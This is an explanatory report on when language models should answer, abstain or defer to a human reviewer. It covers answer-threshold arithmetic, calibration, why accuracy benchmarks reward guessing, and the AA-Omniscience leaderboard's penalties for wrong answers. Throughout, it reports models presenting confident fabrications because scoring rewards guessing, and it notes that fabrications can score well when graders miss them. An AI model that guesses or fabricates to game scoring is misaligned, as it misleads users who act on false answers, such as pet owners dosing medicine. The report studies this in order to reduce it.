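# Why AI models answer when they should abstain, and how high-stakes questions can be routed to abstention or human review

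## When a model should answer and when it should abstain

A large language model, the kind of software behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can produce a fluent reply to almost any question, even when it has no good basis for an answer. Researchers call a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact a hallucination. The alternative is to abstain, which means declining to give an answer, for example by saying "I don't know" or asking for missing information. An assistant that abstains too rarely gives its users false statements, but it is not much use if it abstains too often. Whether it should answer depends on how likely the answer is to be right and how serious a mistake would be.

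Whether a model should answer depends on the consequences of an error as well as on its confidence. Suppose someone asks an assistant for the usual starting dose, per kilogram of body weight, of prednisone, a steroid that vets prescribe to dogs, and the model's best answer has an 80% chance of being right. If the person is filling in a quiz sheet, the assistant should answer, because a blank earns nothing and a wrong answer loses a point at most. If she is about to give her dog the tablets, a one-in-five chance of a wrong dose is a good reason to tell her to call the vet.

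In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) draw the same contrast between a made-up expansion of an acronym and a false elevator capacity. They also point out that OpenAI's published specification for its models ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, but doesn't give the size of either gap. Settling the prednisone question requires numbers for those gaps.

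### The answer threshold

Give a right answer 1 point and an abstention 0, and take away L points for a wrong answer. L is the error penalty. If p is the probability that the answer is right, answering earns on average

p − L(1 − p).

Abstaining earns 0, so answering is the better choice when this expression is positive. Rearranged, the condition is

p > L / (1 + L).

The right-hand side is the answer threshold, t. For the prednisone question, with p at 80%, it works out as follows.

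| Error penalty L | Answer threshold t | Average score for answering at p = 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −1.0 |

When wrong answers carry no penalty, a model should guess whenever it has some chance of being right, like a student taking a test that counts only right answers. When a wrong answer carries a penalty of 9, the model should decline questions it has an 80% chance of answering correctly, even though it would have gotten four out of five of them right. Declining questions the model would have answered correctly is called over-abstention, and a high confidence threshold always causes some of it.

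Papers in this field state the rule using different scoring scales, but the scales lead to the same behaviour. Kalai and colleagues give t points for an abstention and none for an error. At a threshold of 85%, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 0.15 points for a correct answer, deducts 0.85 for a mistake and gives zero for an abstention.

The idea is much older than language models. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derived the best rejection rule for pattern-recognition systems and described how their errors trade off against their rejections. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) restates Chow's "reject option" in terms of losses. The system should abstain when its expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from rejecting. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 1/(1 + L) for a rejection,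 this rule gives the threshold above.

L is hard to estimate in practice, so an operator may prefer two quantities that are easier to measure. Coverage is the share of queries that the system answers. Selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. An assistant that answers 600 questions out of 1,000 and gets 30 of them wrong has a coverage of 60% and a selective risk of 5%. The operator can cap selective risk and maximize coverage, or fix coverage and minimize selective risk. Franc and colleagues proved that a rule like Chow's, with a cut-off on the expected loss of each answer, solves both problems. Under a 1% cap on selective risk, the system can still give individual answers that have more than a 1% chance of being wrong, because surer answers lower the average.

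### Where the probability comes from

All of this assumes that p is known. A scoring rule provides an incentive, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes, but does not ensure that the model can accurately estimate its chance of success. Whether it has a usable estimate depends largely on how developers trained it.

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of one) across a large body of text. It learns what recurs in that text, such as spelling and the names of capital cities, but birthdays follow no pattern and many appear only once. Kalai and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that a pretrained model's hallucination rate on such facts is at least roughly the fraction that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong, even if the data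 contain no errors.

In preference training, which comes later, people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict which response people will prefer. The reward model's scores then guide the assistant's training. This makes the assistant more pleasant to use, but *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) observes that it can also treat abstention as unhelpful.

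Many developers then add reinforcement learning on problems with known solutions, often in mathematics or programming. A program marks the model's attempts, and training makes the successful kinds more likely. In the standard version, an abstention earns no more than a wrong answer, so L is zero. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared successive training stages of Tülu 3, an openly released family of models, and found that the reinforcement learning stage reduced abstention on questions where the models should have abstained.

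The threshold rule needs calibration, meaning agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. For example, when a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Pretraining tends to produce a weak form of calibration, because a model with skewed probabilities could still lower its training loss by correcting them. Later training stages can make calibration worse. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, measured small open models from four training recipes and found that overconfidence on multiple-choice questions was about 9 percentage points higher after preference training than before.

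Calibration is not enough either. A model that reports 60% confidence on every drug question, and is right on 60% of them, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores are no help in deciding which answers to let through.

### When a human can take the question

So far an abstention has earned nothing. In many settings the system can instead escalate, that is, pass the query or a drafted answer to a stronger model or a human reviewer. Suppose a vet is on call who always answers correctly and whose time costs h points. Escalating then earns 1 − h, and the model should answer by itself only when p − L(1 − p) is greater than that, which means

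p > 1 − h / (1 + L).

With L = 9 and h = 0.5, the threshold is 95%, against 90% with no vet available. The formula and its figures are this report's own arithmetic and assume a perfect reviewer. If the vet's time gets cheaper, at h = 0.1, the model needs to be 99% sure. At h = 1, her correct answer is worth no more than it costs, so the threshold returns to L/(1 + L). Above h = 1, abstaining is better than calling her. A good reviewer at a reasonable price therefore raises the model's threshold, even when errors carry no penalty. For example, with L = 0 and h = 0.5, the model should hand over any question on which it is less than 50% sure.

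The study of such choices is called "learning to defer". *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) treats plain abstention as a special case with a single expert and a constant cost. The constant cost is a strong assumption. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), the experts have limited capacity, so the cost of one more referral depends on how many cases are already waiting. The threshold should therefore fall when a backlog raises h.

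*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) applies a rule of the same form to predictions of whether the Columbia River will be warmer than 18°C on a given day, which can harm salmon. The system either accepts a classifier's prediction or sends it to an expert. In the paper's illustrative scenario, a missed warm day is as bad as 100 reviews, and a false alarm is as bad as three. With a perfect reviewer, a prediction of "safe" should go to review once its chance of being wrong exceeds 1%, and a prediction of "too warm" once that chance exceeds 33%. A single L for a whole domain couldn't reflect this difference, and an overdose and an underdose of prednisone presumably deserve different penalties too.

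Yu and colleagues then compared two ways of estimating the chance of error. One applied Chow's rule to the classifier's own confidence, and the other used a separate model trained on six groups of warning signals. The separate model ranked errors slightly better (0.889 against 0.869, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), but it led to a higher loss (0.567 review units a day against 0.416) and sent 44% of days to review instead of 31%. It had to estimate risks near 1% from only 1,195 training examples, and at such a low threshold a small error in the estimate changes the decision. High-stakes questions generally raise this problem, because a large penalty for errors lowers the threshold to a level where errors are rare and there is little evidence about them.

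### Three reasons to abstain

The threshold formula covers cases where the model may not know the answer. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, distinguishes two other reasons to abstain: the question may have no answer, or answering it may conflict with human values.

Kirichenko and colleagues give an example of a question that nobody could answer as written. An owner writes that her dog was prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, without mentioning the dog's weight. The answer is 30 mg for a 6 kg dog and 150 mg for a 30 kg dog. The model would have to ask for the weight, because more medical knowledge would not help. Questions with false premises, matters of taste and unsolved problems also belong in this category. Skill at abstaining on one kind of question does not carry over to another. Among the models they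 tested, which date from 2024 and early 2025, abstention was close to perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers and close to zero on a medical set.

Sometimes "cannot tell" is the correct answer. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates AI agents on a clinical-audit task in which the agent reads a patient's record and returns yes, no, or one of two "indeterminate" verdicts, one for missing data and one for medical ambiguity. Whether a clinician then reviews the verdict is a separate decision, since an agent can be quite sure that the data are missing.

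Policy refusals don't depend on p. If someone asks how much prednisone would harm a neighbour's dog, the model should decline even if it is nearly certain of the answer. Wen and colleagues account for this by scoring each case from 0 to 1 on the answerability of the question, the model's confidence, and the acceptability of the exchange. If any score is zero, the system abstains completely. For scores in between, the designer has to decide how to combine them.

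A hedged response such as "It's probably this dose, but check with your vet" is an answer rather than an abstention, because it gives a dose that the owner can act on and that can be wrong. Papers define abstention differently, so their abstention rates are often not comparable. Wen and colleagues use "partial abstention" for a response that declines and then guesses anyway, while Kirichenko and colleagues count caveats and expressions of uncertainty as abstentions. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that "I would guess" doesn't fit properly into their own categories of correct, incorrect and abstaining responses. Hedges do have an advantage, since the reader usually has more information about the stakes than the model has and can decide whether "80% sure" is sure enough. But the figure has to be calibrated, and some users disregard such warnings.

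### Where the decision happens

The simplest approach is to let the model decide whether to answer or write "I don't know". There is only weak evidence that models weigh the stakes when they decide. Moon gave small open models a threshold in the prompt and sometimes added a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain". At a threshold of 75%, the added line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, so the models were responding to the wording rather than the threshold. *Honesty over Accuracy* reports that eleven frontier models almost never abstained, whether the stated penalty was 1 or 100. However, Kalai and colleagues did see four frontier models abstain more as the threshold rose.

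A router, a component that assigns each query to a model or person, can also make the decision. Routing from the question alone is difficult because the question often gives little indication of where the model's reasoning will go wrong. In a cascade, where each answerer in a chain either answers or passes the query on, the decision can wait until there is a draft to inspect. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that makes the decision during generation. A small added network reads the model's internal state as it writes and stops it when the estimated chance of a correct final answer falls below the value of the fallback, which corresponds to 1 − h in the formula above when L is zero. On a set of olympiad problems, the model Phi-3 was right 16% of the time. When the method abstained on 90% of the problems, 64% of the remaining answers were correct,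 against 34% for the comparison methods. That is a large gain, but the selective risk is still 36%, which is too high for veterinary use.

Using code to decide whether the model should answer still requires good probabilities. Moon also tested a threshold in ordinary code, applied to the model's recalibrated estimate of the probability that its answer was true. This guaranteed that coverage never rose as the threshold went up. But when Moon calibrated the method on one set of trivia questions and tested it on another, it scored worse at a 75% threshold than the plain instruction to answer or abstain.

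A verification gate is a check outside the model that withholds an answer unless it passes, so it relies less on the model's confidence. If the gate is "hard-blocking", the user cannot see an answer that fails. For prednisone, the gate might look up each dose in a veterinary drug reference and hold back any reply that disagreed with it, however confident the model was. This would catch a wrong dose per kilogram, but not a correct one multiplied by the wrong weight, unless someone had built a check for that too.

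## Test scoring: why accuracy benchmarks favour guessing

Developers compare language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The main result they report is usually accuracy, the share of all questions that a model gets right. Wrong answers and abstentions both score zero under this measure, which is equivalent to setting the error penalty L used above to zero.

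*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 preprint by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, argues that pretraining makes some false statements unavoidable, and that this kind of accuracy scoring keeps hallucination going by discouraging developers from replacing those statements with "I don't know". A reworked version appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang work or have worked at OpenAI, and the fourth author, Santosh Vempala, is at Georgia Tech.

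### Errors that begin in pretraining

A pretrained model has some probability of writing any possible statement. Kalai and colleagues derive that it will make errors even if its training text contains no falsehoods.

Their proof relates writing to a simpler task, which they call "is it valid?". A classifier sees a statement and has to accept it as valid or reject it as an error. Half of the statements come from the same source as the training text, so they are valid, and the other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as the classifier: accept a statement if the model's probability of writing it is above a cut-off, and reject it otherwise. Call the number of possible valid statements V and the number of possible errors E, and put the cut-off at 1/E. The theorem is then

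generation error rate ≥ 2 × classification error rate − V/E − δ,

where δ is the gap between the total probability that the model places above the cut-off and the total that the training source places there.

When the classifier accepts an error, the model writes that error with a probability above 1/E. The classification test spreads half its weight over all E errors, so each has a weight of only 1/(2E). The error therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's. The classifier can also wrongly reject valid statements to which the model assigns low probability. If δ is small, the model has to place about as much probability below the 1/E cut-off as the source does. Valid statements below the cut-off can account for at most V/E of that probability, so nearly all the rest goes to errors.

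Suppose a person's birthday never appeared in the training text, and the model gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. That probability, 1/365, is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. It is right about the false dates and wrong about the true one, which carries half the weight, so its error rate is 50%. By the theorem, the generation error rate is at least 2 × 50% − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

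The V/E term is small for dates because there are far more wrong answers than right ones. For true-or-false questions, V/E is too large for the bound to be useful, so Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound for multiple choice that replaces the factor of 2 with 2(1 − 1/C), where C is the number of options. The δ term is small because pretraining pushes it towards zero. A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors, but it matches ordinary text so badly that its δ is close to 1, and the theorem then sets almost no minimum on its error rate.

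The theorem links hallucination to anything that makes classification hard. Counting letters, for example, is difficult for models because they process text as tokens, which often span several letters. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly released model, how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials.

### The singleton rate

The first section gave a simpler bound for facts without a pattern, such as birthdays. It is based on the share of these facts that appear only once in the training data. Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate and calculate it by dividing the number of questions answered exactly once in the data by N, the number of training examples.

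The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of past observations that occurred only once to estimate the chance that the next observation will be something new. If 20% of the birthday statements in the data are about people who appear once, then about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source would be about people the data don't mention. A model can memorize the birthdays in its data, including those that appear once, but it can't work out the others. If it writes about the missing people as often as the source does, it will get about 20% of birthday statements wrong.

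The theorem holds with 99% probability and subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for sampling error, where N is the number of training examples. With a million examples, this margin is about 12 percentage points, so a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of at least about 8%. With a billion examples, it guarantees at least about 19%. Kalai and colleagues cite later experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely support the relationship between singleton rate and error rate.

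The singleton rate doesn't explain every hallucination. References to books and articles tend to appear many times, on web pages, in CVs and in other publications, so their singleton rate should be low. Yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest this could be because the model is poorly suited to the task, since a neural network recalls titles less reliably than a database would.

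Adding many "I don't know" responses to the training text would not remove the problem either. Kalai and colleagues construct a learner that memorizes every answer in its data. On other questions, it abstains exactly as often as the source does and otherwise guesses at random. Its δ is zero, yet it still errs at close to the singleton rate, because how often other people abstain doesn't indicate which answers the learner lacks.

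The bound does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished assistant, because it applies to models that closely imitate their training text, and later training can deliberately make a model depart from that text. An assistant that wrote "I don't know" for every unfamiliar birthday would predict text poorly but make no errors on those questions. It could still be well calibrated in the sense that the answer threshold requires, because that concerns its confidence in its answers rather than how closely it imitates its training text.

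OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's summary of the preprint, likewise states that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. It adds that abstaining may be easier for a small model. For example, a small model that has learned no Māori can decline every question in Māori, whereas a model that has learned some has to estimate which of its answers are likely to be correct.

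### Why abstaining never wins under accuracy

Later training could therefore teach a model to abstain, but a developer who does this may see the model's test scores fall. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response on a test that awards either 1 or 0 for each response and always gives an abstention 0 (Observation 1). However unsure the test-taker is about which answer the grader will accept, the grader must accept some answer, and the number of possible answers is finite, so at least one of them has a probability above zero of scoring 1. Giving that answer therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining.

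Accuracy scoring favours guessing over abstaining, however small the chance of being right. A model that guesses 10,000 unknown birthdays will get about 27 right on average, while a model that declines to answer will get none. Accuracy would rank the first model higher, even though it had made more than 9,900 false statements.

Accuracy benchmarks give a wrong answer and an abstention the same score. Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's Model Spec, which instead ranks abstaining above answering wrongly. Any penalty for wrong answers would make the scores match that ranking.

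### Ten benchmarks and how they treat "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten evaluations behind four popular leaderboards and found that nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The nine include GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice exams; SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software problems; and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions from dozens of fields.

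The exception is WildBench, which uses language models to grade replies to real user chats on a 10-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 points to a reply that does not meaningfully help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some issues, such as factual errors or hallucinations. A reply of "I don't know" might therefore earn a few points, but a reply containing a hallucination could earn more.

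Ten evaluations is a small sample, but a reasonable one for a claim about the scores that developers advertise. Google and OpenAI have both published results on GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Some tests do reward abstention. HELM, a Stanford project that runs hundreds of evaluations, includes some that allow "I don't know". One of these, a test of social bias, has many questions to which the correct answer is that nobody can tell.

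Humanity's Last Exam also reports a calibration error, but this measure does not necessarily penalise wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model would have a calibration error of zero if it answered every question wrongly and stated 0% confidence each time.

### Two models on SimpleQA

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as in which years the Mexican politician Santa Anna was vice president. Kalai and colleagues tested two of OpenAI's smaller models on it, first with the questions alone and then with an added statement that wrong answers carried no penalty.

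| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | none | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | none | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | no penalty, so guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | no penalty, so guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini's accuracy is 4.6 points higher than GPT-5-mini's, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer loses one point, GPT-5-mini scores −4.8 per hundred questions and o4-mini scores −56.2. GPT-5-mini is ahead at any penalty above about 0.08 points, so almost any penalty would rank these two models in the same order.

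However, GPT-5-mini was wrong on more than half of the 37% of questions it answered. Both models have negative scores with a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, so both would have done better to leave the whole test blank.

The last two rows suggest that GPT-5-mini was abstaining mostly on questions it would have got wrong. When instructed to guess, it answered an additional 62% or so of the test. This added 5.8 points of right answers and 55.9 points of wrong ones, so only about 9% of the additional answers were right, compared with 43% of those it gave without the instruction. It also overtook o4-mini on accuracy, so its lower score without the instruction came from its reluctance to guess, not a lack of knowledge.

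### Open rubrics

Kalai and colleagues call a question "open rubric" if it includes the scoring rules for errors and abstentions. For a penalty of 1, the text added to the question might state that right answers earn 1 and wrong answers −1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. For a penalty of zero, the added text instructs the model to make its best guess. Questions in an ordinary, "closed rubric" test don't include scoring rules.

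Exams for people have long subtracted marks for wrong answers. *Paper close reading* (2026), a LessWrong forum post commenting on the preprint, gives the example of the SAT, the American college admission test. Until 2016, the SAT deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a five-option question. That sets the answer threshold at 20%, the chance that a blind guess is right, so guessing raised a student's expected score as soon as they could rule out one option.

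Vempala (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the preprint, proposed the same kind of scale for models, with +1 for a right answer, 0 for expressing uncertainty and a negative score for an error. But a hidden penalty has to be the same for every test-taker, and no single penalty suits both a quiz and a question about a drug dose. If the penalty is wrong for the purpose, an overconfident or underconfident model can outscore one that judges its answers well. Stating the penalty avoids this and lets testers check whether a model abstains more when the penalty is higher. Kalai and colleagues want open-rubric versions of existing benchmarks because tests designed to measure hallucination rarely reach the main leaderboards.

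They then tested whether open rubrics would make a technique for reducing hallucinations more attractive to a developer. In this technique, a consistency check, the model answers a question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, the system gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. In February 2026 they ran all 4,326 SimpleQA questions on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The table gives average scores per question without and with the check.

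| Model | Closed, L = 0 (accuracy) | Closed, L = 1 | Open, L = 0 | Open, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's accuracy, shown in the first column, by between 3 and 13 points. It also removes many errors, which a developer who watched only accuracy would miss. The share of questions answered wrongly, which is the difference between the first two columns, fell from about 44% to 14% for GPT-5 and from about 30% to 20% for Claude Opus 4.5.

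With open rubrics, the check raised the scores of all four models at every penalty, including zero. At zero, however, Kalai and colleagues used a different check. Abstaining has no benefit when errors aren't penalised, so each model instead picked the better of its two answers, which raised its score by one or two points. The abstaining version would presumably still have lowered accuracy. An open rubric lets a system use that version when errors are heavily penalised and turn it off when guessing is better.

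The results in the table also suggest that much of the effect comes from the penalty itself rather than from announcing it. At a penalty of 1, the check helped all four models when the question did not mention the penalty, and at least as much as when it did. Announcing the penalty mainly helped models without the check. Grok 4's score, for example, rose from 0.02 to 0.22. A leaderboard could therefore remove much of the reward for guessing by subtracting points for errors, without changing its questions.

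At penalties of 3 and 9, every model without the check scored below zero, even though the question stated the scoring terms. A negative score means that more than a quarter of the answers given were wrong at a penalty of 3, and more than a tenth at a penalty of 9. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but still far too rarely, and abstaining on all 4,326 questions would have scored higher than any of them did.

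Kalai and colleagues used default settings and did not equalize costs, so the table is not a proper ranking of the four models. They have ties to OpenAI, but the scoring they propose does not obviously favour the company's models, since Gemini 3 Pro has the highest score in every column.

### How much of the habit benchmarks explain

Observation 1 shows that accuracy scoring rewards guessing, but Kalai and colleagues do not measure how much hallucination this causes in the assistants people use. They argue that developers choose data, architectures and training methods partly by their effect on benchmark scores, so guessing persists. Measuring the effect would take something like two development programmes, identical except that one is guided by accuracy and the other by penalized scores, and a count of the hallucinations each produced in ordinary use.

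Vempala described the work behind the preprint as entirely theoretical. The later experiment used finished models, so it shows which technique a score would favour, but not whether that score would have led developers to build different models. The authors' claims vary in strength. The preprint's abstract presents changes to the scoring of existing benchmarks as the only remedy, while OpenAI concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but says they encourage guessing.

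Some evidence suggests that the pressure is not overwhelming. *Paper close reading* asks why hallucination rates at the leading companies have fallen while their benchmark scores kept climbing, if developers train for benchmarks that reward guessing. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5-mini even though it had lower SimpleQA accuracy than the older o4-mini. Kalai and colleagues accept that hallucination rates have dropped substantially and that many techniques reduce them. They may still be right that accuracy scores slow this progress, but their paper does not show by how much.

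*Paper close reading* covers only the preprint's abstract and introduction, and acknowledges that the rest may answer its objections. It does include a small check of the preprint's opening example, in which Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, told it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Given the same prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 replied that they didn't know, while DeepSeek's current chat model again invented a date three times. The DeepSeek model chose "I don't know" once the prompt offered it as an option. These are single prompts and prove little, but all three developers face the same leaderboards, so something else must account for the difference between their models.

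*Paper close reading* also discusses whether a developer could train a model to guess on multiple-choice tests and nowhere else. GPT-5-mini comes fairly close to this, since one added sentence cut its abstentions from 63.2% to 1.5%. If models can learn to treat tests and ordinary questions differently, accuracy benchmarks need not harm users much. But a model can only make the distinction if something in the question marks it as a test. A plain SimpleQA question looks just like one a user might ask, unless an open rubric is included with it.

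A more serious difficulty is that graders make mistakes. The commentary suggests that human graders and reward models cannot always spot a plausible falsehood, and that training then reinforces it. Penalties do not solve this, because they apply only to the errors that the grader catches. If the grader accepts a fabricated answer with probability q and otherwise deducts L points, fabricating scores q − L(1 − q) on average. This is positive whenever q is greater than L/(1 + L), the ordinary answer threshold. With a penalty of 3, fabricating has a positive average score if the grader accepts more than 75% of fabricated answers. That is unlikely for SimpleQA, where the grader is given the correct answer. It is more plausible for a long reply about an obscure subject, and Kalai and colleagues note that language models used as graders sometimes mark long, incorrect solutions to maths problems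 as correct.

Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. The owner who asks about prednisone for her dog does not specify a nine-point penalty for a wrong dose, so an assistant has to infer the stakes from her question. An open-rubric test does not measure that ability, because it states the penalty. A closed-rubric test could measure it if its designers set each question's penalty to match the harm a wrong answer would do, but they would first have to agree on how bad each harm is.

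## AA-Omniscience: ranking models when wrong answers cost points

Kalai and colleagues want penalties for wrong answers on the leaderboards where developers already compete. At least one now has them. In November 2025 Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, launched AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that takes off a point for each wrong answer. The company reported in its launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

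### The questions and the marking

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version of the test, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. An automated agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from academic and industry sources and reworded or dropped ambiguous ones. For example, models had to name the 2020 Privy Council case that addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. The team also tried the questions on existing models to make sure the questions were hard enough, so error rates are probably much higher than on everyday questions.

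Models answer from memory, without web search or documents. They are instructed to give only the answer and told that admitting they don't know is better than being wrong. This prompt is close to what Kalai and colleagues call an open rubric, but it omits the size of the penalty.

A second language model then sorts the answers into four groups. For a question about the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. The fourth group, "not attempted", includes replies that admit ignorance and then name two candidates. A correct answer earns 1 point, an incorrect one loses 1, and answers in the other two groups score 0. The error penalty L is therefore 1, which puts the answer threshold at 50%. The Omniscience Index is the average score multiplied by 100, so it runs from −100 to 100.

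A model that declined every question would score 0. At launch, that would have put it fourth out of 36.

### What the "hallucination rate" measures

Artificial Analysis also publishes each model's accuracy and a "hallucination rate", which is

wrong answers / (wrong + partially correct + unanswered).

The denominator leaves out the questions the model got right, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. This differs from the selective risk defined earlier, which is the share of the model's answers that are wrong. Three models from the launch show how much the two can differ.

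| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 46% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |

The last two columns can be calculated from the first two, ignoring partially correct answers. "High" refers to how much the model reasons before it answers.

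When the benchmark launched, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, 26%, which was less than a third of GPT-5's. But it knew so few of the facts that, when it did answer, it was wrong about as often as GPT-5. The chance that one of its answers was false was therefore much higher than 26%.

Because the wrong answers are a fraction of the questions not answered correctly, the three published figures are linked:

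index = accuracy − hallucination rate × (100 − accuracy).

Any two of them give the third, apart from rounding.

### Results on version 1.0

Claude 4.1 Opus led at launch with an index of 4.8, and only GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 also scored above zero. Google's Gemini 3 Pro overtook them within days. It scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, and its accuracy was 14 points higher than Grok 4's. It took the lead by answering more questions correctly, but it still guessed at nearly all the rest. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported its hallucination rate as 88%.

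In late April 2026, different models led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard for knowledge and for caution. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, but an index of only 20, so it must have answered about 37% of the questions wrongly. That makes its hallucination rate about 86%. Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, 17%, but its index was no higher than GPT-5.5's, so by the formula its accuracy can't have been above about 32%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest index, 33.

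Some later models made progress by guessing less. In May, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) put that model's hallucination rate at 61%, down 31 points from its predecessor, and gave this as the main reason its index had risen by 11 points. By early September, GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* with an index of 44, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%, but its index and accuracy imply a hallucination rate of about 73%, meaning it still guessed on most of the questions it didn't know the answer to.

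### Version 1.1

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the question set. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected others, and added new ones. It also renamed the index the "Net Score". Most models score lower on the new version, although Fable 5.1 rose from 43 to 46. Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable, so the rise in the top score from 44 in September to 54 in November doesn't measure progress.

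At the start of November, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with a score of 54, Claude Opus 5.5 second with 48 and Fable 5.1 third with 46. Newer models may have changed the order since. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, now leads the overall ranking in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*.

Carbon's hallucination rate was 11%. With a score of 54, that implies an accuracy of about 58.6%:

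58.6 − 0.11 × (100 − 58.6) = 54.

Fable 5.1's accuracy was 68%, which with a score of 46 implies a hallucination rate of about 69%:

68 − 0.69 × (100 − 68) = 46.

Fable 5.1 therefore answered more questions correctly, but it also got 22% of all the questions wrong, compared with less than 5% for Carbon. Of the questions each model answered, Fable 5.1 got about 24% wrong and Carbon about 7%.

On Artificial Analysis' own figures, Gemini 4 Argon was the model least likely to hallucinate, with a rate of 4%. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) wrongly says it was Carbon, another Google model. Argon was outside the top three on score, so its accuracy can't have been much above 48%. The article also takes Carbon's top score of 54 as a sign that even the best models are far from reliable at recalling facts. But most of the 46 points that Carbon missed were for questions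 it declined or answered only in part. Wrong answers account for about 9 of those points, nearly 5 from deductions and the same again from the points that right answers would have earned.

### What a larger penalty would do

The penalty doesn't have to be 1, and 1 is mild for questions about drug doses or court deadlines. Jackson and colleagues consider lowering it to 0.5, partly because a model that refuses every question scores so well. The table shows the two scores recalculated at several penalties, assuming the models would have given the same answers at each penalty.

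| Error penalty L | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy) | 59 | 68 |
| 0.5 | 56 | 57 |
| 1 (published score) | 54 | 46 |
| 9 | 18 | −130 |

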